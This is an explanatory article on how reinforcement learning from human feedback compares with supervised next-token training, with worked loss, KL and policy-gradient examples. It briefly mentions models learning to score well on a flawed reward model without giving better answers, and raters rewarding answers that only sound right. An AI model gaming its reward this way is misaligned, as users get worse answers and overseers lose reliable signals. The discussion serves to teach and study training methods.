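# Reinforcement learning from human feedback compared with next-token prediction for helpfulness

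## How language models are trained, first on text and then on human judgements

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing until it predicts well what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude then go through more training, and for several years the best-known part was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by scoring responses, and developers then adjust the assistant to produce responses that score higher. How much RLHF adds to helpfulness beyond prediction alone depends first on what "prediction alone" means.

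### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and repeats.

Training uses text that already exists. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the probability of a passage as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that product, which turns it into a sum:

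loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

The training text might contain the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after the first five words, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss. If the probability is 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The training algorithm calculates which way to move each of the model's parameters to reduce the loss, moves them slightly, and goes on to the next batch of text.

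The result is a base model, which is very good at continuing documents and continues a user's request as if it were the start of one. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the problem this caused with GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next word of internet text, while customers wanted it to carry out tasks. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 replied with requests to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. This is useless as an answer but reasonable as a continuation, since a page with one such exercise probably has several.

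Base models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, but they still keep generating text after they have answered a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues a fragment about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Tülu 3 went through several kinds of further training, though, so these two outputs cannot show which kind made the difference.

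### The same loss on better examples

One remedy is to train the model on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers. People write the answers, or developers collect them from other models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction training on these demonstrations.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula as pretraining, but Lambert lists three differences in how it is applied. Engineers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions. They put special markers around each turn to show who is speaking. They also adjust the model in smaller steps. For the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, the peak learning rate fell thirtyfold, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning.

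An exercise in the code that accompanies Lambert's book shows the effect. It trains a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples, and prints the model's responses to fixed prompts every 50 steps. At the start the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps it answers concisely and stops, although nobody has scored or compared any of its responses.

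"RLHF compared with next-token prediction" can mean comparing a model trained on scores with a base model, which may not answer at all. It can also mean comparing it with a model that has had supervised fine-tuning, which answers readily but has still been trained only on next-token prediction. The gap with a base model is bound to look large, and a modest set of good examples would probably close much of it. The comparison with a supervised model is therefore the better test of whether scores add anything.

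### Comparisons, a reward model and a policy update

Classic RLHF starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. This is necessary because people next judge the model's responses, and there is little to learn from comparing two responses that both fail to answer the prompt.

The judgements are usually comparisons between answers. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more cautious, but the comparison does not record which of these differences mattered. Liu and colleagues argue for collecting such data because people often find it much easier to choose between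 two answers than to write an ideal one.

Next, developers train a reward model on the comparisons. They take a language model and replace its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single number. That number is the score, r, of a response to a prompt.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is *e* raised to the power of a score, this becomes

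P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same result as scores of 101 and 100, and a score on its own does not show that a response is good.

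The reward model's loss follows directly. For each comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores the chosen response higher by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected response higher by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the push to change the gap is about 2.7 times stronger. Liu and colleagues point out that minimizing this loss is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses if the model's internal representation of the text is fixed. According to Lambert, developers usually train on the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.

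The formula makes the strong assumption that each response has the same strength for everybody. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must beat C 88% of the time, whether or not people's real choices fit that pattern. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. Lambert considers the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair as long as nobody treats the score as a measurement of quality.

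The last step changes the assistant itself. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the assistant is now the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training repeats a short loop:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm, in the early studies proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring ones less so.

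The algorithm also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, normally the supervised model it started from. During this training, the reward model scores the responses, so no person needs to read them. Where the reward model is wrong, the policy can learn to score well without giving better responses.

### Scores, reinforcement learning and extra data

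This pipeline adds three things to supervised fine-tuning: judgements of whole responses, reinforcement learning (in which the model trains on responses it has just generated), and a lot of human data. Discussions of RLHF often treat them as one. By Lambert's count, the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and then another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

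Developers can use some of these without the others. In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's parameters. In rejection sampling, developers use the scores to select responses, then train the model on them as demonstrations with plain next-token prediction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning needs no human comparisons when a program can check the answer, as in arithmetic.

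| Method | Judges whole responses | Uses reinforcement learning | Needs human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | No |
| Best-of-n sampling | Yes | No | Yes, for the reward model |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | No | Yes, for the reward model |
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the reward model |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Yes | Yes | No |

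The table shows the usual arrangement. An AI judge can replace the people in any of the rows that need comparisons.

When an RLHF model beats a supervised model, the result is therefore evidence for the comparisons, the extra data and the reinforcement learning combined. Few headline results include either of the controls needed to separate their effects. An experimenter would have to keep the comparisons and change only the algorithm to credit reinforcement learning in particular, and spend an equal labelling budget on more demonstrations to rule out extra data as the explanation.

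### From games to the assistants of 2026

The method was first used outside language. An early system, TAMER, learned from people who rated an agent's actions as it acted. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip looked better. They trained a reward predictor on the answers and trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. Agents learned to play competitively without access to the game's score. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019. Lambert finds their work strikingly similar to current practice, as it already used reward models and KL distances. Researchers then used the method for summarisation in 2020, later for answering questions with a web browser, and then for following general instructions with InstructGPT in 2022. When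 OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had trained the model with RLHF, using the same methods as InstructGPT but with slight differences in data collection.

In 2026, human preference scores are one of several training signals. Developers now tend to use programs to check results where they can. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, because a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the model being trained can exploit. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems has also become a larger part of training. DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025, used 147,000 GPU-hours for it, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model, and Lambert reports that the compute for such stages has kept growing.

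Open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way, as *What Broke & Why* acknowledges. A request for advice on a difficult email, for example, has no answer key. One response is to use a rubric, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes as a way of breaking quality into explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and the results add up to a single reward. The method therefore depends heavily on how good the judge is.

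The developers of two large open models combined these signals very differently. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a training stage in which NVIDIA used both human-preference rewards and automatic checks, sending each sample to whichever scorer suited it. NVIDIA then trained a separate "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. In that run, an AI judge compared each response with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4. The final Nemotron 3.5 Super learned to match the token probabilities of this teacher, and of others for reasoning, software and vision, on text it had generated itself. The alignment teacher supplied 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second.

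According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which learns to give each response a single score. For tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained also judges responses using rubrics, and DeepSeek trains this judging with reinforcement learning too. The company reports superior performance with a minimal set of human annotations.

Researchers cannot tell what human preference scores contribute by studying only an assistant built like this, because too much else went into it. Better evidence comes from experiments that add one training stage at a time, but many of those use older and simpler pipelines.

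People are still part of the process. NVIDIA trained the AI judge for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) partly on human comparisons, including votes from a public website where users choose between anonymous models, and rewarded the judge for matching human rankings. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company still gives to paid workers.

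## What exact imitation fails to capture

Developers use supervised fine-tuning to get good answers, but the loss they minimise measures how much probability the model gives to the particular answers in the examples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives three reasons why a model can have a low loss and still answer badly. The loss treats serious and trivial errors alike. It rewards the model for reproducing every example, including the poor ones. And a model in use has to continue its own text, which may be unlike the text it learned from. Other writers have added that examples never show what to avoid, that people can recognise better answers than they can write, and that training a model to copy facts it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

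Arguments like these can show that predicting examples and giving good answers are different objectives, but not how much the difference matters. That depends on how flawed the examples are and how imperfectly the model copies them. Most of these arguments would not apply to a model that perfectly copied perfect examples.

### Serious and trivial errors cost the same

Suppose the next word in an example answer is "big", and the model gives "big" a probability of 0.25 and "large" 0.75. In another example, the next word is "Canberra", as the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" 0.25 and "Sydney" 0.75. The loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, in both cases. But "large" serves the reader as well as "big", while a model that samples from these probabilities names the wrong capital three times out of four.

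More training would reduce both losses, and a model that matched careful examples exactly would name Canberra every time. The equal penalty does harm only when the model cannot get everything right and has to trade some errors against others. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that ordinary training makes this trade badly, because common, easy tokens such as stock phrases take up most of the training signal and the rare tokens that decide whether a piece of reasoning is correct get too little. This is probably less of a problem late in training, since a token the model already predicts well produces almost no gradient.

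Their remedy is still supervised. They multiply each token's loss by a weight, Φ:

loss = −Σ Φ(token) × log p(token | earlier tokens)

A weight of zero drops a token, a large weight emphasises it, and a negative weight lowers its probability. Unequal importance is therefore not in itself a reason to use reinforcement learning. But someone has to choose the weights, and many of the methods that Shen and colleagues survey base them on the model's uncertainty or how hard a token is to learn. Neither measure would distinguish the two errors above, where the model is equally unsure about "big" and "Canberra".

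A person comparing two whole answers supplies the missing information, because they will care about the capital and hardly notice the adjective. But that information is crude. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a score arrives only at the end of a response and doesn't show which parts affected it. The training algorithm has to infer that from many responses. Stiennon and colleagues measured how closely log probability tracks people's judgements of summaries.

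### Copying the whole mix

If 60% of the example answers are mediocre, the model with the lowest possible loss also gives mediocre answers 60% of the time, because any other share would fit the examples less well.

The mathematics behind this uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. Writing p for the examples and q for the model,

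forward KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

reverse KL = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

Minimising the next-token loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL. If the examples contain a kind of answer that the model almost never gives, the ratio of its probability in the examples to its probability under the model (p/q) becomes very large, so the model does best to spread its probability over everything in the examples, which is called mode-covering. The reverse KL weights each answer by the model's own probability, so it heavily penalises answers that the model often gives but the examples rarely contain, and adds no penalty for answers the model never gives. A model that minimises it tends to settle on one common kind of answer, which is called mode-seeking.

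For example, suppose 49% of the emails in a training set are formal, 49% are casual and 2% are an awkward mixture. Suppose also that a limited model must either produce each kind a third of the time or produce formal emails nearly every time.

| | Formal | Awkward mixture | Casual | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 49% | 2% | 49% | | |
| Model that spreads | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
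| Model that picks | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the model that spreads its probability across styles, even though a third of its emails are awkward, while reverse KL is lower for the model that nearly always writes formally. Both measures would be zero for a model flexible enough to match the examples exactly, so the choice between them matters only for models that can't match them exactly.

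*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which fitting rare outputs makes a model worse on common ones. The model generates strings of 0s and 1s and has one adjustable setting, between 0 and 1. For strings of 100 digits, the right output in 99% of cases is a run of fair coin flips, which requires a setting of 0. In the other 1% it is all ones, which a higher setting fits better. Moving the setting from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by about 38 nats on each rare string and raises it by about 0.13 on each common one. The average loss is therefore lowest at 1, where each digit in the common case is a 1 about 52.5% of the time instead of 50%. As strings get longer and the rare case correspondingly rarer, the model's error relative to the best available setting grows in proportion to length, even with unlimited data.

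RLHF differs from exact imitation in two ways. It is mode-seeking, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to minimising a reverse KL, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Its target distribution also depends on the reward model's scores. The second difference matters more, because mode-seeking around the original examples would favour the most common kind of answer, which would be mediocre if 60% of the examples were.

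Simple changes to how a supervised model generates text have the same limit. Developers can make its output less scattered by always taking the most probable token, which is called sampling at "temperature 0". Stiennon and colleagues did this for all their models in the final human evaluations because it worked better than more random sampling, so their supervised baselines already had the benefit. They also mention beam search, which keeps several partial continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. It can improve quality significantly but can also produce repetitive text. Both methods look for probable text, and probability is a good guide to quality only if the examples are mostly good.

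Developers could deal with mixed quality by removing the bad examples. Shen and colleagues cite LIMA as evidence that a small, clean set can work well, since the model reached strong results with only about a thousand high-quality examples. If every remaining example is good, a developer wants the model to copy all of them. This seems to me the best defence of imitation, but choosing the examples takes a judge, and a judge who can sort good answers from mediocre ones could also train a reward model. The argument about mixed quality therefore supports judging answers, but it does little to show whether reinforcement learning is the best use of those judgements.

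### Continuing text the model wrote itself

During training, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, but in use it predicts from tokens it generated earlier. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) explains the concern that one poor token makes the context unfamiliar, which makes another poor token more likely.

Even when one error doesn't make others more likely, errors add up. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token response contains one error on average and is error-free only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Exposure bias would make this worse because each error would raise the chance of later ones. In the extreme case where one error makes every later token wrong, the average number of bad tokens rises from 1 to about 37, and going from 10 tokens to 100 multiplies the number of bad tokens by about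 70 instead of 10. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* gives general bounds from imitation learning research, in which total error grows in proportion to length at best and to the square of length at worst.

Real models fall somewhere between, and researchers disagree about where. Jiang and colleagues describe the practical importance of exposure bias as debated. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) reports that, in theory, next-token prediction can avoid growing errors altogether if some setting of the model matches the source of the text exactly. If no setting does, errors can grow with length even without exposure bias, as in the coin-flip example. Jiang and colleagues found a fast training method for their simple class of models that limits this growth to the square root of length. They also proved, under a standard assumption about computation, that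 no fast method confined to the same class can do better in general. Their method uses no human scores, so part of the trouble with long outputs may come from how developers fit models to the examples.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) provides some direct evidence of drift in a real language model. It examined a four-billion-parameter student model trained on the outputs of larger teachers. The student's predictions differed depending on whether the text so far was the teacher's or its own, and its errors built up quickly as it wrote. The teacher's predictions on the student's text also moved further from its usual ones as the text got longer. Training a model on its own output therefore removes one mismatch but may introduce another in whatever judges that output.

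RLHF trains a model on its own output, and the usual argument for doing this comes from robotics. A self-driving car trained only on perfect driving has no examples of how to recover when it drifts towards the verge, so engineers let it drift and teach it to steer back. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language models, because a language model can only add tokens. Unless it has some way to backtrack, a false sentence stays in the response whatever comes next.

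A language model can, however, write "that was wrong" and continue correctly, and models that reason before answering can do this before the user sees the final answer. Shen and colleagues complain that supervised examples rarely teach such recoveries, because they present every earlier step as correct. Developers could write examples that contain a mistake and its correction, but the mistakes that matter most are the ones a particular model tends to make, and developers need to look at that model's output to find them. So the case for fresh samples still holds, but it is weaker than the driving comparison suggests.

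### Examples without counterexamples

Demonstrations show a model what to do, but not what to avoid. Goldberg calls this the first convincing reason he found for reinforcement learning, and bases it on learning theory. If a teacher illustrates "capital city" with Paris, Tokyo and London, a learner could reasonably conclude that the capital is always the largest city. A careless or hostile teacher could keep choosing examples that fit this rule forever. A learner who can ask whether Sydney is Australia's capital can discover the mistake, provided that the teacher answers truthfully.

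Next-token prediction does push some probabilities down. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising "Canberra" lowers "Sydney". But it lowers every alternative, good or bad, so an example containing "big" also lowers "large". Goldberg discusses the complaint that imitation therefore penalizes good paraphrases, but is unpersuaded that this is a core issue because supervised training works so well in practice.

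Negative examples help when they show which of the model's responses are worse than others. In a method called SPIN, developers treat each demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one, without anyone judging either. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple version of SPIN makes the same updates as supervised fine-tuning, on average. Lowering the probability of all the model's own responses equally has no net effect, because the probabilities must still sum to one. DPO and the negative weights that Shen and colleagues describe can also use information about which responses are worse, so this is an argument for comparisons, not specifically for reinforcement learning.

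### Judging and writing

An annotator with ten minutes might write a passable letter of condolence, but could probably pick the kinder of two letters even if it were better than anything they would have written. A model that perfectly imitated the annotator's letters would write passable ones, while a model trained on their choices could improve for as long as they can still tell which letter is better. Liu and colleagues add that qualities such as politeness, tone and creativity are hard to pin down in a single "correct" response, which a demonstration has to be.

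Swamy and colleagues have developed a formal version of the appealing intuition that judging an answer is easier than writing one. In their version, a judge is easier to learn than a writer. The intuition fails wherever a good answer is hard to recognise, a problem that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised in a talk in April 2023. The Decoder reported that he gave the example of a single error in 100 lines of code and said RLHF relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right". Raters may lack the information to check a claim, and Schulman said it was getting very hard for them to keep up with the models. Where checking is harder than it looks, training on raters' choices can reward answers that only seem good.

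Demonstrations can also come from sources other than the annotator, such as an expert, a stronger model, or rejection sampling, which already depends on somebody's judgement.

### Copying facts the model does not have

Schulman's talk also contained the best-known argument against pure imitation. He described a base model as containing a kind of graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with the answer "Solo". The example teaches the model to state the fact if it is already in the graph, but to produce a plausible answer anyway if it isn't. The annotator cannot tell which is happening, because they do not know which facts the model has.

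Goldberg argued this at length and concluded that developers "must use RL training" for questions that call on the model's knowledge. Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in 2021, in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. A person who knows more than the model acts with justified confidence. A model that imitates this person copies the confidence but guesses at what it doesn't know, and its behaviour doesn't show that it is guessing.

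A score could in principle fix this. If a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. Goldberg suggests a reward roughly like this and warns that it is hard to get right, since the model may start refusing to answer too often. Schulman thought supervised examples could teach a model how to express doubt, but that it would need reinforcement learning to learn when to express it.

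Ordinary RLHF does not supply such a score. As Schulman acknowledged, a reward model built on rankings carries little information about how much more correct one answer is than another. If raters cannot spot a confident falsehood, training may even reward it. In a comment on Goldberg's essay, one reader objected that the supervised model in the InstructGPT results made things up less often than the RLHF models. Another replied that this was true only at the largest model size. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) still describes the effect of RLHF on such errors as debated.

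Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) later tested the claim about imitation in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S base model could ever answer them, and varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning examples. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned the unknown facts, it got more of the other questions wrong. After training only on unknown facts, it answered 37.5% of test questions correctly if training stopped early, and 25.8% if training continued until it had memorised the examples. With facts it already knew, though not reliably, the figures were 43.6% and 43.2%. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevents most of the harm.

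But a drop in accuracy does not show that the model has learned to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this explanation against others by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. If the damage came from learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have caused it. After training on a million invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. In their main experiment, they prevented most of the loss while still training on demonstrations, by penalising the model for moving away from its earlier predictions, much as the KL penalty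 does in RLHF.

That is strong evidence about why models lose facts they had, but Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned with what a model does when it never had the fact. Imitation does seem to matter there. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in the unfamiliar examples it was trained on. If the answer in those examples is "I don't know", the model learns to give that answer. Fine-tuning cannot be the only cause of hallucination, since *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models make confident wrong predictions as soon as they begin to acquire facts.

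Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the original argument most closely in *Stick to What You Know*. They broke example answers into separate claims, checked which ones a small Qwen base model could recall, and trained versions of the model on different proportions of known claims. They used the same prompts and the same number of refusals (302 of 2,079 examples) for every version. They then asked each version for biographies of 500 people.

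| Known claims in the examples | Refusals out of 500 | Claims with support, when the model answered | Total supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

Training on examples full of unfamiliar claims almost eliminated refusals, as Schulman and Goldberg would have predicted. The amount of text per example also varied somewhat. The cautious version gave less correct information overall. In a related test, a version trained only on claims it could recall also refused more questions it should have answered.

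Becker and colleagues also tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute. It refused 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after DPO, and 229 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, so later training can teach a model to hold back. But when Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on demonstrations limited to what it could recall, it refused 120 without any scores or reinforcement learning. Goldberg was right about the danger in ordinary demonstrations, but too quick to conclude that only reinforcement learning could remove it.

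## How a score changes which responses a model gives

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both work by making pieces of text more or less probable. They differ in where the text comes from and how much each piece counts.

### Two gradients

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇log π(y|x), has one number for each of the model's parameters. Together the numbers give the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable. Supervised fine-tuning averages this gradient over the examples:

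supervised update = average of ∇log π(y|x), with y from the examples

PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. They average over responses that the model has just generated, and multiply each one by a weight:

policy-gradient update = average of (r − b) · ∇log π(y|x), with y from the model

Here r is the response's score and b is a baseline, such as the average score of the model's responses to that prompt. Training makes responses that score above the baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable.

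Lambert derives the second formula from the goal of raising the expected score, Σ π(y|x) r(x,y). The gradient of that sum is Σ r(x,y) ∇π(y|x), which covers every possible response, so nobody can compute it directly. But ∇π equals π · ∇log π, so the gradient equals the average of r · ∇log π over the model's own responses, which can be estimated from a batch of samples. This estimate doesn't use the gradient of the score, so the score can come from a reward model, a person or a program that checks answers.

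Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇log π over the model's own responses is zero. Scores of 100, 101 and 102 differ by the same amounts as 0, 1 and 2, but without a baseline, the higher scores would make every update strongly raise the probability of the sampled response. The effect of the differences between scores would become clear only after a great many samples.

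Suppose a customer asks how to dispute a charge on a bank statement. The model gives an evasive answer 60% of the time, a vague one 30% and a complete one 10%. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so the average score is 0.5. Suppose also that the model has one adjustable number for each kind of answer, and turns the three numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The average push on each number is then:

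| | Evasive | Vague | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Push from a demonstration of the complete answer | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| Push from the policy gradient | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

At first, the policy gradient pushes the vague and complete answers up equally, because the complete answer's score exceeds the average by three times as much as the vague answer's, but the model gives the complete answer a third as often. Once the average score passes 1, the vague answer is below average and training pushes it down.

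A demonstration of the complete answer pushes the model toward it much harder than a score does through the policy gradient, and the difference grows as the answer gets rarer. If the model gave the complete answer once in 10,000 attempts, the push would be almost 1 from a demonstration and about 0.0002 from the policy gradient. Demonstrations are therefore far more efficient for introducing a good answer that somebody already has. Scores are better suited to choosing among answers the model already gives, some of which may be better than any in the examples.

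### One score for every token

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the simplest policy-gradient methods multiply every token's gradient by the same weight, (r − b). Suppose the model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia but wrongly says it was founded in 1788. If the response still scores 0.8 above the baseline, the update makes "1788" more probable along with "Canberra".

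The mistake should average out, because responses with the right date should score slightly higher, but this can take a long time. Suppose the right date adds 0.1 to the score, everything else in the response makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the model gives each date half the time. It then takes about 1,600 samples for the difference between the two groups' average scores to reach twice its standard error. In real training, it helps that a model uses the same parameters for many prompts and can learn about dates from all of them. Lambert adds that the noise is worse when most scores are 0 or 1 than when they cluster closely together.

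REINFORCE leave-one-out is a way to get a good baseline that takes little compute. It generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the average score of the others. If four responses score 0, 0, 1 and 2, their weights are −1, −1, +0.33 and +1.67. Every token in the best response gets a weight of +1.67, including any that made the response worse.

How developers weight tokens in training can also favour long or short responses. If they average over each response first, each token counts for a quarter in a four-token response and a seventh in a seven-token one, so a bad long response loses less probability per token than a bad short one. Lambert warns that length biases like this can make a model overthink if they favour long responses, or discourage approaches that need more text if they favour short ones.

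### The penalty and the best possible policy

If training maximised the score alone, the model would end up giving only the highest-scoring wording of the complete answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Even a perfect reward model would not prevent it, because any probability left on a lower-scoring response reduces the average score. Keeping a spread of answers is useful because the spread gives a measure of the model's uncertainty, and because the single most probable output is often poor. They concede that there is a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation.

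There is a second reason for restraint, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, mention: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on. RLHF therefore maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where E is the average over the model's own responses, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how much each unit of departure from it costs.

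This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, leaving out x,

objective = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

= −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantities π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

With this substitution, the objective becomes

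objective = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

Z does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the highest possible value is β log Z, and only π\* reaches it.

In the bank example with β = 1, the evasive answer has a weight of 0.60 × e⁰ = 0.60, the vague answer 0.30 × e¹ ≈ 0.82, and the complete answer 0.10 × e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing by their total of about 2.15 gives the second row of this table:

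| | Evasive | Vague | Complete | Average score | KL from reference | Chance that two answers are the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 34% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 51% |
| β = 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 90% |

### What reweighting can change

In the solution, the ratio between two responses depends only on their original ratio and the gap between their scores:

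π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

The scores change how likely the model is to give each response it could already produce, which can make it much more helpful. For example, Rafailov and colleagues want a model to know about a misconception that half of people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Reweighting is much less effective in practice when good answers are very rare. Suppose there is also a brilliant answer to the bank question that scores 5, but the reference model gives it once in a million attempts. The formula raises its probability to about 1 in 14,500 at β = 1 and to 61% at β = 0.25. But training uses samples instead of evaluating the formula. An answer has to appear in a sample to get a score, and this one has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples.

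*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that any exact wording of a long response is extremely improbable. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 50%, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. In practice, training depends on how often the model gives roughly the right kind of answer, because making one complete answer more likely tends to make similar ones more likely too. Training can also reach rare answers in stages, if partial improvements score higher and appear often enough. This is another reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning, which uses good demonstrations to make useful answers common enough for training on scores to reinforce.

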